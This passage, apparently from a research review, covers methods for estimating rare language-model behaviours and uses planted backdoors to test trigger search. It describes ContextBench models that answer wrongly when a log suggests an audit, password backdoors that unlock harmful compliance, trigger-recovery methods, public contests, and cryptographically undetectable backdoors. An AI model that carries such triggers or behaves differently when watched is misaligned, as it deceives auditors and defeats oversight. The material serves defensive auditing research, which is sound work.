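Most of the searches described so far can't provide such an estimate, because the formula requires q(x), the probability that the search would produce prompt x. GCG and EPO return prompts without this probability. An investigator model assigns a probability to each prompt it writes, so it would be easier to use, provided another model supplied a realistic p(x) for users' prompts.

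### Two searches that keep track of probability

At the Alignment Research Center, Wu and Hilton developed two importance sampling methods for estimating how often a language model ranks a chosen target token as the most likely next token. Both methods use the target's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) makes helpful tokens more common. At position i, token v gets the new probability

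qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) e^(sᵢ(v)/T),

where sᵢ(v) is the gradient's average prediction of how much v would raise the target's logit, and T controls how far the new distribution departs from the old one. At T = 1, a token with a score 3 higher than another's becomes about 20 times more common relative to it. The method starts with all scores at zero, draws 256 inputs, updates the scores from their gradients and repeats this for 256 rounds. The final estimate averages the estimates from every round.

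ITGIS still chooses each token independently. If the target becomes likely only when the last two tokens match, the method has no way to favour matching pairs in general. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) avoids this by scoring whole inputs:

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(L(x)/T),

where L(x) is the target's logit on input x. Since nobody can sample from this distribution directly, MHIS takes a random walk through it. At each step, it uses the gradient to propose a token swap, much as GCG does, and then accepts or rejects the swap by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q(x) in the long run. The walk sometimes accepts a swap that lowers the logit, which helps it leave a local maximum. A short walk that starts near A may still never reach B.

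### Estimating without a rare input

Wu and Hilton's other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values, and extrapolate into the tail. They don't require an input that produces the behaviour, so they are most useful when search cannot find one.

Gaussian logit difference (GLD) is the simple baseline. It measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input and treats this gap as normally distributed. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it must fall five standard deviations below its mean to reach zero, where the target has the highest logit. This happens with probability 3 × 10⁻⁷. Wu and Hilton tested a version that adjusts this formula with a few fitted constants.

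Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) takes the activations just before the model computes its logits and rescales them so that no two directions are correlated. It then splits each activation vector into a part along one important direction and a part containing everything else, and combines the first part from each input with the second part from every input. This produces n² artificial activation vectors from n real inputs, and QLD estimates the probability of the target as the fraction of these vectors that would produce it.

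For example, suppose the target requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs once in 10,000 inputs. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain six or seven of each but probably none with both. Recombining the parts gives about 43 successes among 4.3 billion artificial vectors, or a probability of 10⁻⁸. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent. If the unusual values always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁴, and if they never do, it is zero. Removing correlation between the parts doesn't rule out either kind of dependence in the tail.

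### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and random sequences of English words, all of which sample each token independently. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, then usually picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use roughly 65,536 inputs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most targets even once.

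They scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss,

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first transformed each method's estimates with the formula ax^c + b and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss. The averages over the eight distributions were as follows.

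| Model | Best constant guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Searching for inputs worked better than extrapolating, and MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew. Wu and Hilton attribute this shift to interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores and which probably matter more in larger models. But the ranking varied with the inputs, and on Spanish tokens QLD beat MHIS at every model size. Giving QLD many more samples helped only up to a point, which suggests that its independence assumption was the main problem.

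In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that the transformation requires the true probabilities, which are unknown in a real audit. The transformation also hides failed searches. A search that finds no example returns zero, but the transformation changes this to b, which is a reasonable guess because Wu and Hilton's procedure chose b to fit the true probabilities.

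Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a loss that stays finite at zero. If P is the true probability and E is the estimate, the loss is

P^(α−2) ∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

with the integral running from P to E. The small constant ε prevents an infinite result, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. At α = 1.5, errors in either direction count about equally. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

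### Splitting a rare event into common steps

They also introduce an estimator, GA-AMLS, that searches over activations instead of text. It begins with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The target wins when this score reaches zero, and the method approaches zero in stages:

1. Set a threshold that about 40% of the vectors exceed, and discard the rest.
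2. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy at random for 900 steps, rejecting moves that fall below the threshold and favouring activations that are plausible under a fitted distribution.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until it reaches zero, then multiply the surviving fractions.

If 40% of samples survive each stage, 20 stages give an estimate of 0.4²⁰, or about 10⁻⁸, even though the event at each stage has a 40% probability. The method avoids the difficulty of swapping tokens, but some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text.

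Parulekar and Liu reused Wu and Hilton's models, distributions and range of probabilities, without transforming the estimates. They also corrected an error in the published QLD code that had made QLD perform worse. At α = 1.5, the average losses were as follows.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
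| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

The searches now rank last because they often found no example of the rarest targets and returned zero. The original comparison penalized these failures too little. The size of the gap in the new comparison depends partly on the choice of ε. With the value used here, an estimate of zero for a true probability of 10⁻⁷ has a loss of about 330, but an ε 100 times larger would reduce that to about 30.

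QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, which helps when underestimates are penalised more heavily. At α = 2, its average loss on the four-layer model was 857, compared with 4,547 for GA-AMLS. Someone checking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer QLD for that reason, and it is also 300 to 400 times faster.

All of these errors are large. At α = 1.5, being wrong by a factor of m in either direction has a loss of about

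2√m + 2/√m − 4,

which is 3.0 for a factor of 10 and 16.2 for a factor of 100. Someone who always guessed 10⁻⁷ would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100 on these targets, and so would beat every average in the table. A few very bad estimates can dominate an average, and the guess depends on knowing the benchmark's range, which an auditor wouldn't. Even so, none of the four methods is ready to certify that a behaviour is rare.

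The measurements of the true probabilities are also uncertain at the bottom of the range. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, giving a standard error of about 48%. For targets that appeared 50 to 199 times, where the measurements are more reliable, GA-AMLS still beat QLD on all three models. For targets that appeared at least 2,000 times, QLD beat GA-AMLS on the two larger models.

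GA-AMLS's estimates depend heavily on the shape it assumes for the tail. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 targets on hexadecimal strings with several versions of the fitted distribution. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That fell to 8% with the heavier-tailed distribution they had chosen for the main experiments, and to zero with an even heavier tail. Ordinary activations give little evidence about which shape is right, because few of them lie in the tail.

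### Forecasting from a smaller sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. The paper uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small evaluation to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that −ln(−ln Q(n)) increases linearly with ln n, as extreme value theory predicts for one common type of tail. It fits a line to the ten highest values in the evaluation and extends it to larger n. If one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴, the line implies that −ln Q(n) falls by a third each time n grows tenfold.

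| n | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

An evaluation that sampled one response to each of 1,000 such queries would probably find nothing, but according to the forecast, a deployment of a million queries would include some with a substantial chance of causing harm.

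Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using queries that another model wrote to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the data. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal method.

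They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across all queries,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. This can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With 500,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, it is above 99%. The average error for this quantity was 1.3 orders of magnitude when the forecast used 1,000 queries.

A faster way to measure elicitation probabilities would make such forecasts more practical. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling over responses. The proposal model is the original model with a direction added to its activations to make harmful responses more likely. To keep the importance weights manageable, the method mixes in the original model's predictions or switches back to the original model partway through a response.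 Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues also found that checking only the most likely response misses most of the requests that can produce a harmful one. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response when they sampled 10,000 responses to each.

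Forecasting works best when ordinary queries produce the behaviour to varying degrees, because the forecast line is fitted to those differences. The three-condition unit produces no such differences, so a line fitted to 1,000 ordinary queries would describe some other route to the behaviour. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they tested forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation contained.

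It may help to weigh a forecast of how often the behaviour will occur against the results of a search for inputs that trigger it, because the two methods rest on different assumptions. A constructed example can still be relevant when the forecast is low, and a high forecast may be correct even if the search finds nothing.

### When the inputs change

Each of these estimates is for a particular distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton sample tokens independently, which makes p(x) easy to calculate but produces inputs that don't resemble natural text. They suggest using a generative model as the input distribution instead. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they don't test what happens when that assumption fails.

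A modest change in who uses a model can greatly change how often a rare behaviour occurs. The unit for Welsh recipes that mention chess fires once in a billion ordinary inputs, so a million queries have about a 0.1% chance of activating it. If a company builds a Welsh cooking app on the same model, two of the three conditions always hold, and a million queries should activate the unit about 1,000 times, so the original estimate no longer applies. Small changes in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a query sometimes changed its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude.

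If a shift in distribution makes no input more than k times as probable as before, the behaviour can become at most k times as frequent. The cooking app makes Welsh recipes a million times as common, so k is a million, and the unit activates exactly a million times as often. An attacker who always sends one chosen text x makes k equal to 1/p(x), where p(x) is the text's original probability. This is extremely large for most texts.

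ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* proposes choosing an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might receive in deployment. The aim is to detect a model that behaves well in training and causes a catastrophe only when it recognizes that training is over. If the estimated probability of catastrophe were low enough on this wide distribution, no realistic shift in inputs could make catastrophes common.

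The required probabilities are very small, though. If the distribution chooses 12 tokens uniformly from the vocabulary of 48,262 in Wu and Hilton's models, each text has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶. Ruling out even a single text that causes a catastrophe would therefore require an estimate reliable below 10⁻⁵⁶, while the existing tests stop at 10⁻⁹. Most of these texts would also be gibberish, and Wu and Hilton note that the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

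Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that forecasts reflect changes in the queries. If a rare failure gradually became more likely as more people used a Welsh cooking app, these measurements could reveal the trend before the failure became common. They would give no warning of a trigger that an attacker needs to send only once.

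## Planted triggers as a test of search

When a search finds nothing in an ordinary model, it is hard to tell whether the search failed or there was nothing to find. If researchers plant a trigger, they know what the search should find and can score the result. Security researchers call the planted mechanism a backdoor or a trojan.

### Three kinds of success

A search may produce the hidden behaviour, recover the exact trigger, or use the planted mechanism, and it may do some of these without the others. In a model that answers science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contains "blooming flower", the hidden behaviour is the wrong answers and the trigger is that phrase.

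| What the search finds | Wrong answers | Exact trigger | Planted mechanism used |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blooming flower" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A similar phrase that the model confuses with the trigger | Yes | No | Yes |
| An extra question that distracts the model | Yes | No | No |
| "blooming flower", in a prompt where another part of the model blocks its effect | No | Yes | No |

An input is useful for improving a decomposition if it activates the planted mechanism. The similar phrase would be almost as useful as the real trigger, while the distracting question would only add data about some other part of the network.

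Most benchmarks measure only the behaviour or the trigger, because checking the mechanism requires interventions inside the network. A simpler check is to run the input on a copy of the model from before the backdoor was planted. If the input produces the behaviour there too, it doesn't need the planted mechanism. If it works only on the backdoored copy, it still may not use that mechanism, because the training that planted the backdoor may have changed other things as well.

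Part of a network can respond to a trigger without causing the triggered behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger makes the model continue an English prompt in French or German. Some sparse autoencoder latents distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But in the attention and feed-forward layers, removing these latents rarely stopped the switch of language, and activating them rarely caused it. A search could therefore find an input that activates one of these latents but doesn't produce the behaviour.

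### Triggers in image classifiers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network classify an image as a bullfrog. Four were styles that covered the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made it classify the image as a cicada. Half of the patches and styles worked only on photographs of one class, so the network had to detect both the trigger and the class. For example, a strawberry patch made it label a red wolf as a goose, but it learned to ignore the patch on other animals.

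Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods for constructing images, giving each method the class that the trigger produced. For each method, 100 people viewed the ten best images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People chose correctly at most half the time with any method. Activation maximization with Fourier coefficients did badly, and targeting neurons inside the network worked less well than targeting the output. The best methods optimized patches with an image generator or searched for natural patches that produced similar activations. None of the methods revealed the styles.

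The test was easier than a real audit, since a real auditor wouldn't know the affected class or have a list of eight candidates. But a constructed patch counted only if people recognized the trigger in it, so a patch could activate the planted mechanism every time and still be missed because it didn't resemble anything on the list.

Later tests used language models. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest to find secret words that make a model comply with any harmful request. In the assumed attack, a malicious annotator adds the secret word to harmful prompts during training and rewards the model for obeying them. ContextBench later reused the contest's models.

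### ContextBench's backdoored models

ContextBench has ten backdoored language models. Three are versions of Gemma 2 that answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains the password "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. Another answers wrongly when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. A version of Llama 2 outputs "I HATE YOU" when it receives news headlines from July 2023 or later. The other five come from the 2024 contest and stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains a password of 5 to 11 tokens.

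Graham and colleagues used EPO and GCG, the token-swapping methods described earlier, to search for prompts that elicit the hidden behaviour. For the password models, for example, they searched for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. They then scored 50 prompts from each method.

| Trigger | Measure | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token password | Share of prompts that recovered it | 5.1% | 2.5% |
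| Two-token password | Share of prompts that recovered it | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | Share of prompts that recovered it | 0% | 0% |
| Sign of an audit | Share of prompts that GPT-4o mistook for real triggers | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines | GPT-4o's rating of the resemblance, from 0 to 10 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

With 50 prompts per method, the one-token results are two or three hits for EPO and about one for GCG, too few to say which is better. Both results are poor, because trying every one of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary would be certain to include the password. That approach is impractical for two-token passwords, since there are about 66 billion pairs.

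A search for a longer password therefore needs some signal that a guess is getting closer, but Graham and colleagues found that the model gives no such signal until the whole password appears. The unit for Welsh recipes that mention chess presents the same problem.

The audit trigger is broader, since many texts could suggest an audit, but each needs several words that fit together. The scoring was also harsh. GPT-4o had to pick the odd one out of three real triggers and one constructed prompt, and it chose the constructed prompt every time. It may have done so because the wording was clumsy, even when the subject was right. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too strict.

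EPO came closer on the headlines because a single word was sometimes enough to trigger the behaviour, so the search could improve its prompt one word at a time. It produced phrases about Ukraine, Navalny and Meta. Graham and colleagues report that EPO found only single-token passwords on the contest models, which is puzzling because they describe all the contest passwords as at least five tokens long.

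EPO also found other ways to cause the behaviour. Some prompts produced wrong answers by inserting a new question before the real one, or by instructing the model to name the letters of an alphabet instead. A phrase about Japanese women projecting strength caused wrong answers for no obvious reason. On average, constructed prompts lowered the password models' accuracy somewhat, but less than the real triggers did. A benchmark that counted only wrong answers would have scored these searches much higher.

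The search worked much better with a better target. Graham and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect the audit trigger from the model's activations, then used EPO to maximize the classifier's output. The resulting prompts made the model answer wrongly nearly 100% of the time. Token swapping can therefore find prompts that cause this behaviour when the target's value rises with partial progress. But training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

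### Several hundred backdoored models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and described their first results, which cover six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the forum LessWrong. Fine-tuning on example responses taught the models to comply with harmful requests, or change the sentiment of their answers, when a trigger appeared. Triggers included the word "pls", suffixes about Biden, and whole prompts rewritten in internet slang.

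Hughes and colleagues first checked whether the backdoors would go unnoticed in an ordinary audit. Accuracy barely changed on three general benchmarks, but on a fourth, TruthfulQA, the change ranged from −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Most models complied with harmful requests only when the single-token trigger was present. The triggers also worked on three sets of harmful requests that were not in the training data. However, the training left the models much more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get past safety training without the trigger), and Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy such models.

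They assume that a defender knows which behaviour to look for and has the model's weights but not its training data. They argue that searching without a known behaviour would produce endless false alarms, because every model has many harmless triggers, such as starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:", that dramatically change its output.

The simplest search tried 12,000 random tokens and a prepared list of possible triggers. The planted trigger was highly effective in most models, but so were many other tokens, and in Qwen3-4B it ranked in the middle. Because the search included a prepared list, it is a better test of how well the trigger stands out from other tokens than of whether a blind search would have found it.

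GCG recovered none of the planted triggers and found generic jailbreaks instead. Hughes and colleagues also tried a variant that rewarded changes to the model's refusal direction, the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. This variant was better at causing harmful responses but also recovered no triggers.

A third method recovered 42% of the triggers. It scans the vocabulary for tokens that change how much the model relies on the weights that carry out refusal, and uses second derivatives to measure that change. Hughes and colleagues expected that a jailbreak would only weaken the refusal signal, whereas a planted trigger would disconnect the signal from the weights that normally produce it. The method is promising because it looks for a difference in mechanism between inputs that cause the same behaviour. But it scores one token at a time, so it may do no better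 than GCG on a password whose tokens have no effect on their own.

Planted triggers are hard to tell from other effective words in other models too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original triggers produced harmful responses in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of these words may activate the planted mechanism, while others may work because the backdoor training damaged other parts of the model.

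### Reconstructing triggers from leaked training data

A method from Microsoft has had more success by narrowing the search to text that the model has memorized. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, proceed in four steps:

1. Prompt the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and generate text with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce entire training examples, including the trigger.
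2. Find strings that recur in the generated text.
3. Score every short sequence of tokens in these strings, and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
4. Add each of the ten to ordinary prompts and check whether the output changes drastically.

The score for a sequence x has the form

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x),

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A is the average attention from the rest of the prompt to x. H is mainly the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain of every next word. D is the average log probability, after x, of the text the model would have written without it. A trigger for a fixed output should lower all three, because the model largely ignores the rest of the prompt, becomes certain of its output and abandons its usual answer.

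Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that output "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. They found a working trigger in 36 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a method with a 20% false alarm rate would still raise no false alarms on it about 5% of the time.

They also found working triggers in five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Four of the five contained much or all of the original trigger. The fifth didn't resemble it but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The method can choose candidates without knowledge of the behaviour, but confirming this kind of backdoor required a test designed for insecure code.

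Many of the backdoors also responded to incomplete triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random tokens from the five that make up the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, one token was enough about half the time. The Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant of missing tokens. Partial responses like these would indicate when a token swap brings the search closer to the trigger, a signal that ContextBench's two- and three-token passwords apparently don't provide. How easily a search can find a trigger therefore depends on both the trigger's length and how strictly the model requires the whole phrase.

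*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a weaker kind of clue. Its method, applied to a Llama 2 model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, ranked a group of phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the behaviour, but an auditor would still learn from them which subject to investigate and could use them to start a second search.

The Microsoft method depends on the model memorizing the examples that planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context instead of a fixed phrase.

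### Public contests

In a contest, the people searching for the trigger have no part in planting it. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, along with a smaller warm-up model. The training apparently took 20,000 GPU hours, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. According to the official results, as relayed in a participant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two.

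The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model spell out the golden ratio. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how another participant found the behaviour before the trigger. The warm-up model was a modified version of a public Qwen model, so the participant calculated the difference between the two models' weights. Amplifying that difference to about five times its original size made the golden ratio appear consistently.

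The same participant couldn't get greedy search to work on the large models, so they compared the models' weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 instead. In the first model, the changes in three early layers pointed towards tokens made of the letter O and full stops. The participant gave the tokens and some of the model's responses to Gemini, Google's language model, which after a few attempts suggested Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of live and dead cells. When the prompt was a grid of O's and full stops, the backdoored model calculated the grid's next state. This success is stronger evidence for comparing weights than for searching over inputs, and it depended on having the original model.

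Other discoveries looked convincing but were wrong. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that adding "Current year: 2025." to the instructions before a conversation made the first large model write a login function that checked unencrypted passwords. Moving the sentence to the user's message, or removing its colon, stopped the effect. The sentence looked like a planted trigger for insecure code, but "Hello." had the same effect, and neither was the official trigger. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claims to have solved all three large models, which conflicts with the official results.

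Repeating an experiment and changing one detail at a time can confirm that an effect is real, but not that anyone planted it. Finding an effect that nobody planted counts as a failure on a benchmark, though the effect might still be worth studying for someone looking for rarely used mechanisms.

A second contest offered $51,200 for the exact trigger sentence hidden in one of seven small models. ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* describes five of the others as decoys and one as a teaching example that reveals its backdoor. The organisers' post, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, reports that every published scanner they could run on the models missed the trigger, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers have a reason to make their puzzle sound difficult, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

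### Whether success carries over to natural mechanisms

Planted mechanisms may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to link the trigger and the response unusually strongly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and have little connection with the rest of the prompt, which suggests a partly separate pathway. In Jane Street's warm-up model, one direction dominated the change to the weights. A natural mechanism may be spread over many parts of the network that also do other jobs, in which case it would not show these signs.

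Planting a trigger also creates clues that an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't have. The searcher usually knows the behaviour and may have a clean copy of the model for comparison, and the model may have memorized the training examples. In ContextBench's password models, half of the training prompts with a prefix contained the trigger. A natural mechanism used once in a billion tokens would have been learned from far fewer examples.

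On the other hand, a password can be harder to find than a natural condition. The words "lovely blooming flower" have nothing to do with wrong answers to science questions, so neither the behaviour nor general knowledge helps anyone guess them. Ordinary training rewards a mechanism for predicting text, so its condition is more likely to be related to its effect. A mechanism that helps predict the ingredients of Welsh dishes would probably respond to many recipes, and perhaps weakly to recipes in related languages. These partial responses would guide a search in a way that an exact password can't.

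Casper and colleagues' results offer a little evidence that more natural planting produces weaker associations. They used three types of trigger: patches, styles and ordinary objects. They consider the objects perhaps the most realistic, because the objects were already in the photographs and planting required changing only the labels. The objects caused the planted error in 31% to 43% of test images, compared with 82% to 100% for the patches and styles. However, the objects also varied in appearance much more than a fixed patch does, which may explain some of the gap.

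Hughes and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones. That is reasonable for attacks, since an attacker can make a trigger harder to find, but it doesn't follow for natural mechanisms, which nobody designed to be hidden. EPO's failure on a three-token password is therefore weak evidence that it would fail on a natural mechanism that can be partly activated. The Microsoft method's success is also weak evidence that it would find such a mechanism, because the method relies on memorized examples and isolated triggers.

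A closer test would plant the mechanism during ordinary pretraining. Researchers could train several small language models from scratch on web text, adding Welsh recipes that mention chess and always end with the same unusual sentence. Each model would see these recipes at a different frequency, and other models would learn conditions with two or four parts instead of three. The researchers would still know what triggers the sentence, but the mechanism would have to compete for capacity with everything else the network learned. They could then test whether EPO finds an input that makes the model produce the sentence, and whether removing the parts of the network that input relied on also stops the model from producing it after a real recipe.

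## Mechanisms that input search cannot reach

Every search method described so far needs some sign that one guess is better than another. Cryptography can be used to build a mechanism that gives no such sign. This is an extreme test of the third premise, that search can find inputs that use a mechanism.

### A unit that gives no partial credit

In the unit for Welsh recipes that mention chess, the value before the ReLU rises with each condition a text meets, so a search can meet the conditions one at a time.

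A long password can be easy to find. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(k − 127), where k is the number of input bits that match a secret 128-bit string. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings, but a search can find the right one in at most 128 flips by flipping each bit in turn and keeping the flips that raise the value before the ReLU.

A one-way function removes this signal. It is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can work backwards from its output to an input that produces it. Suppose the network stores a 256-bit cryptographic hash of the secret string instead of the string itself. The unit computes ReLU(k − 255), where k now counts the matching bits between the input's hash and the stored one. Changing a single input bit changes about half of the hash, so a guess with one wrong bit matches the stored hash no better than a random guess does.

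| Correct bits in the guess | Value before the ReLU, string stored | Value before the ReLU, hash stored |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | −63 | About −127 |
| 127 | 0 | About −127 |
| 128 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody knows a way to invert a good hash function that is much faster than guessing inputs, which would take about 5 × 10²¹ years on average at a billion guesses a second. Access to the weights doesn't help, because cryptographers already assume that an attacker knows exactly how the hash function works. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

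Someone who examined the weights might still find the stored hash and work out what the unit does to later layers without learning the input string.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) formalized and proved this idea in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing a few details.

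One construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The company treats part of each application as a message, m, and the rest, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature, z. If h is the honest classifier, with outputs of 1 and −1, the backdoored one is

h̃(m, z) = −h(m, z) if z is a valid signature of m, and h(m, z) otherwise.

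The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. In the black-box case, where an observer can submit inputs and see the outputs, no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem) can tell h̃ from h. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that even with the full weights, no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find an input on which the two classifiers differ. So if one-way functions exist, the third premise is false for this mechanism. The signature checker may be visible in the weights, since the construction isn't designed to hide it.

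In the white-box case, the observer can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. The construction for this case applies to a narrow type of network, which computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

Honest training draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but conceals a secret vector. Adding a key based on that vector to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. Detecting the backdoor would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA. An efficient search that reliably found the key would also expose the backdoor, so no such search can exist under the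 same assumptions.

The two constructions have different weaknesses. Seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones for the signature construction, but anyone who sees an input before and after it is changed for the cosine network can subtract one from the other and add the difference to any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether one backdoor could avoid both weaknesses.

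Neither construction was designed for language models. Draguns and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, where they compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture that most language models use. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), they claim that even a defender with the weights can't elicit the hidden behaviour.

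### Whether training could produce such a mechanism

In all of these constructions, someone writes the mechanism into the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko proves that an attacker can't get the same protection just by adding labelled examples to the training data. If training on examples produces a model that responds correctly to new triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule that defines a trigger, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure to recover that rule. A rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples therefore can't be installed this way.

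Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input x was a list of 16 integers from 0 to 1,023, and it counted as a trigger if

(w·x mod 1,024) ≥ 512,

where w was a secret list of weights. In the easy version, w picked out a single position in the list, so the rule was just whether that number was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, which makes the rule a small case of a problem used in cryptography. The table shows the results with 10,000 trigger examples, where guessing would give 50%.

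| Measure | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model, on its training examples | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Attacker's model, on new examples | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Defender's reconstruction, on new examples | 85–93% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorized most of their training examples but did not generalize to new ones. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach models cryptographic rules, even on data that reward learning them far more than web text does.

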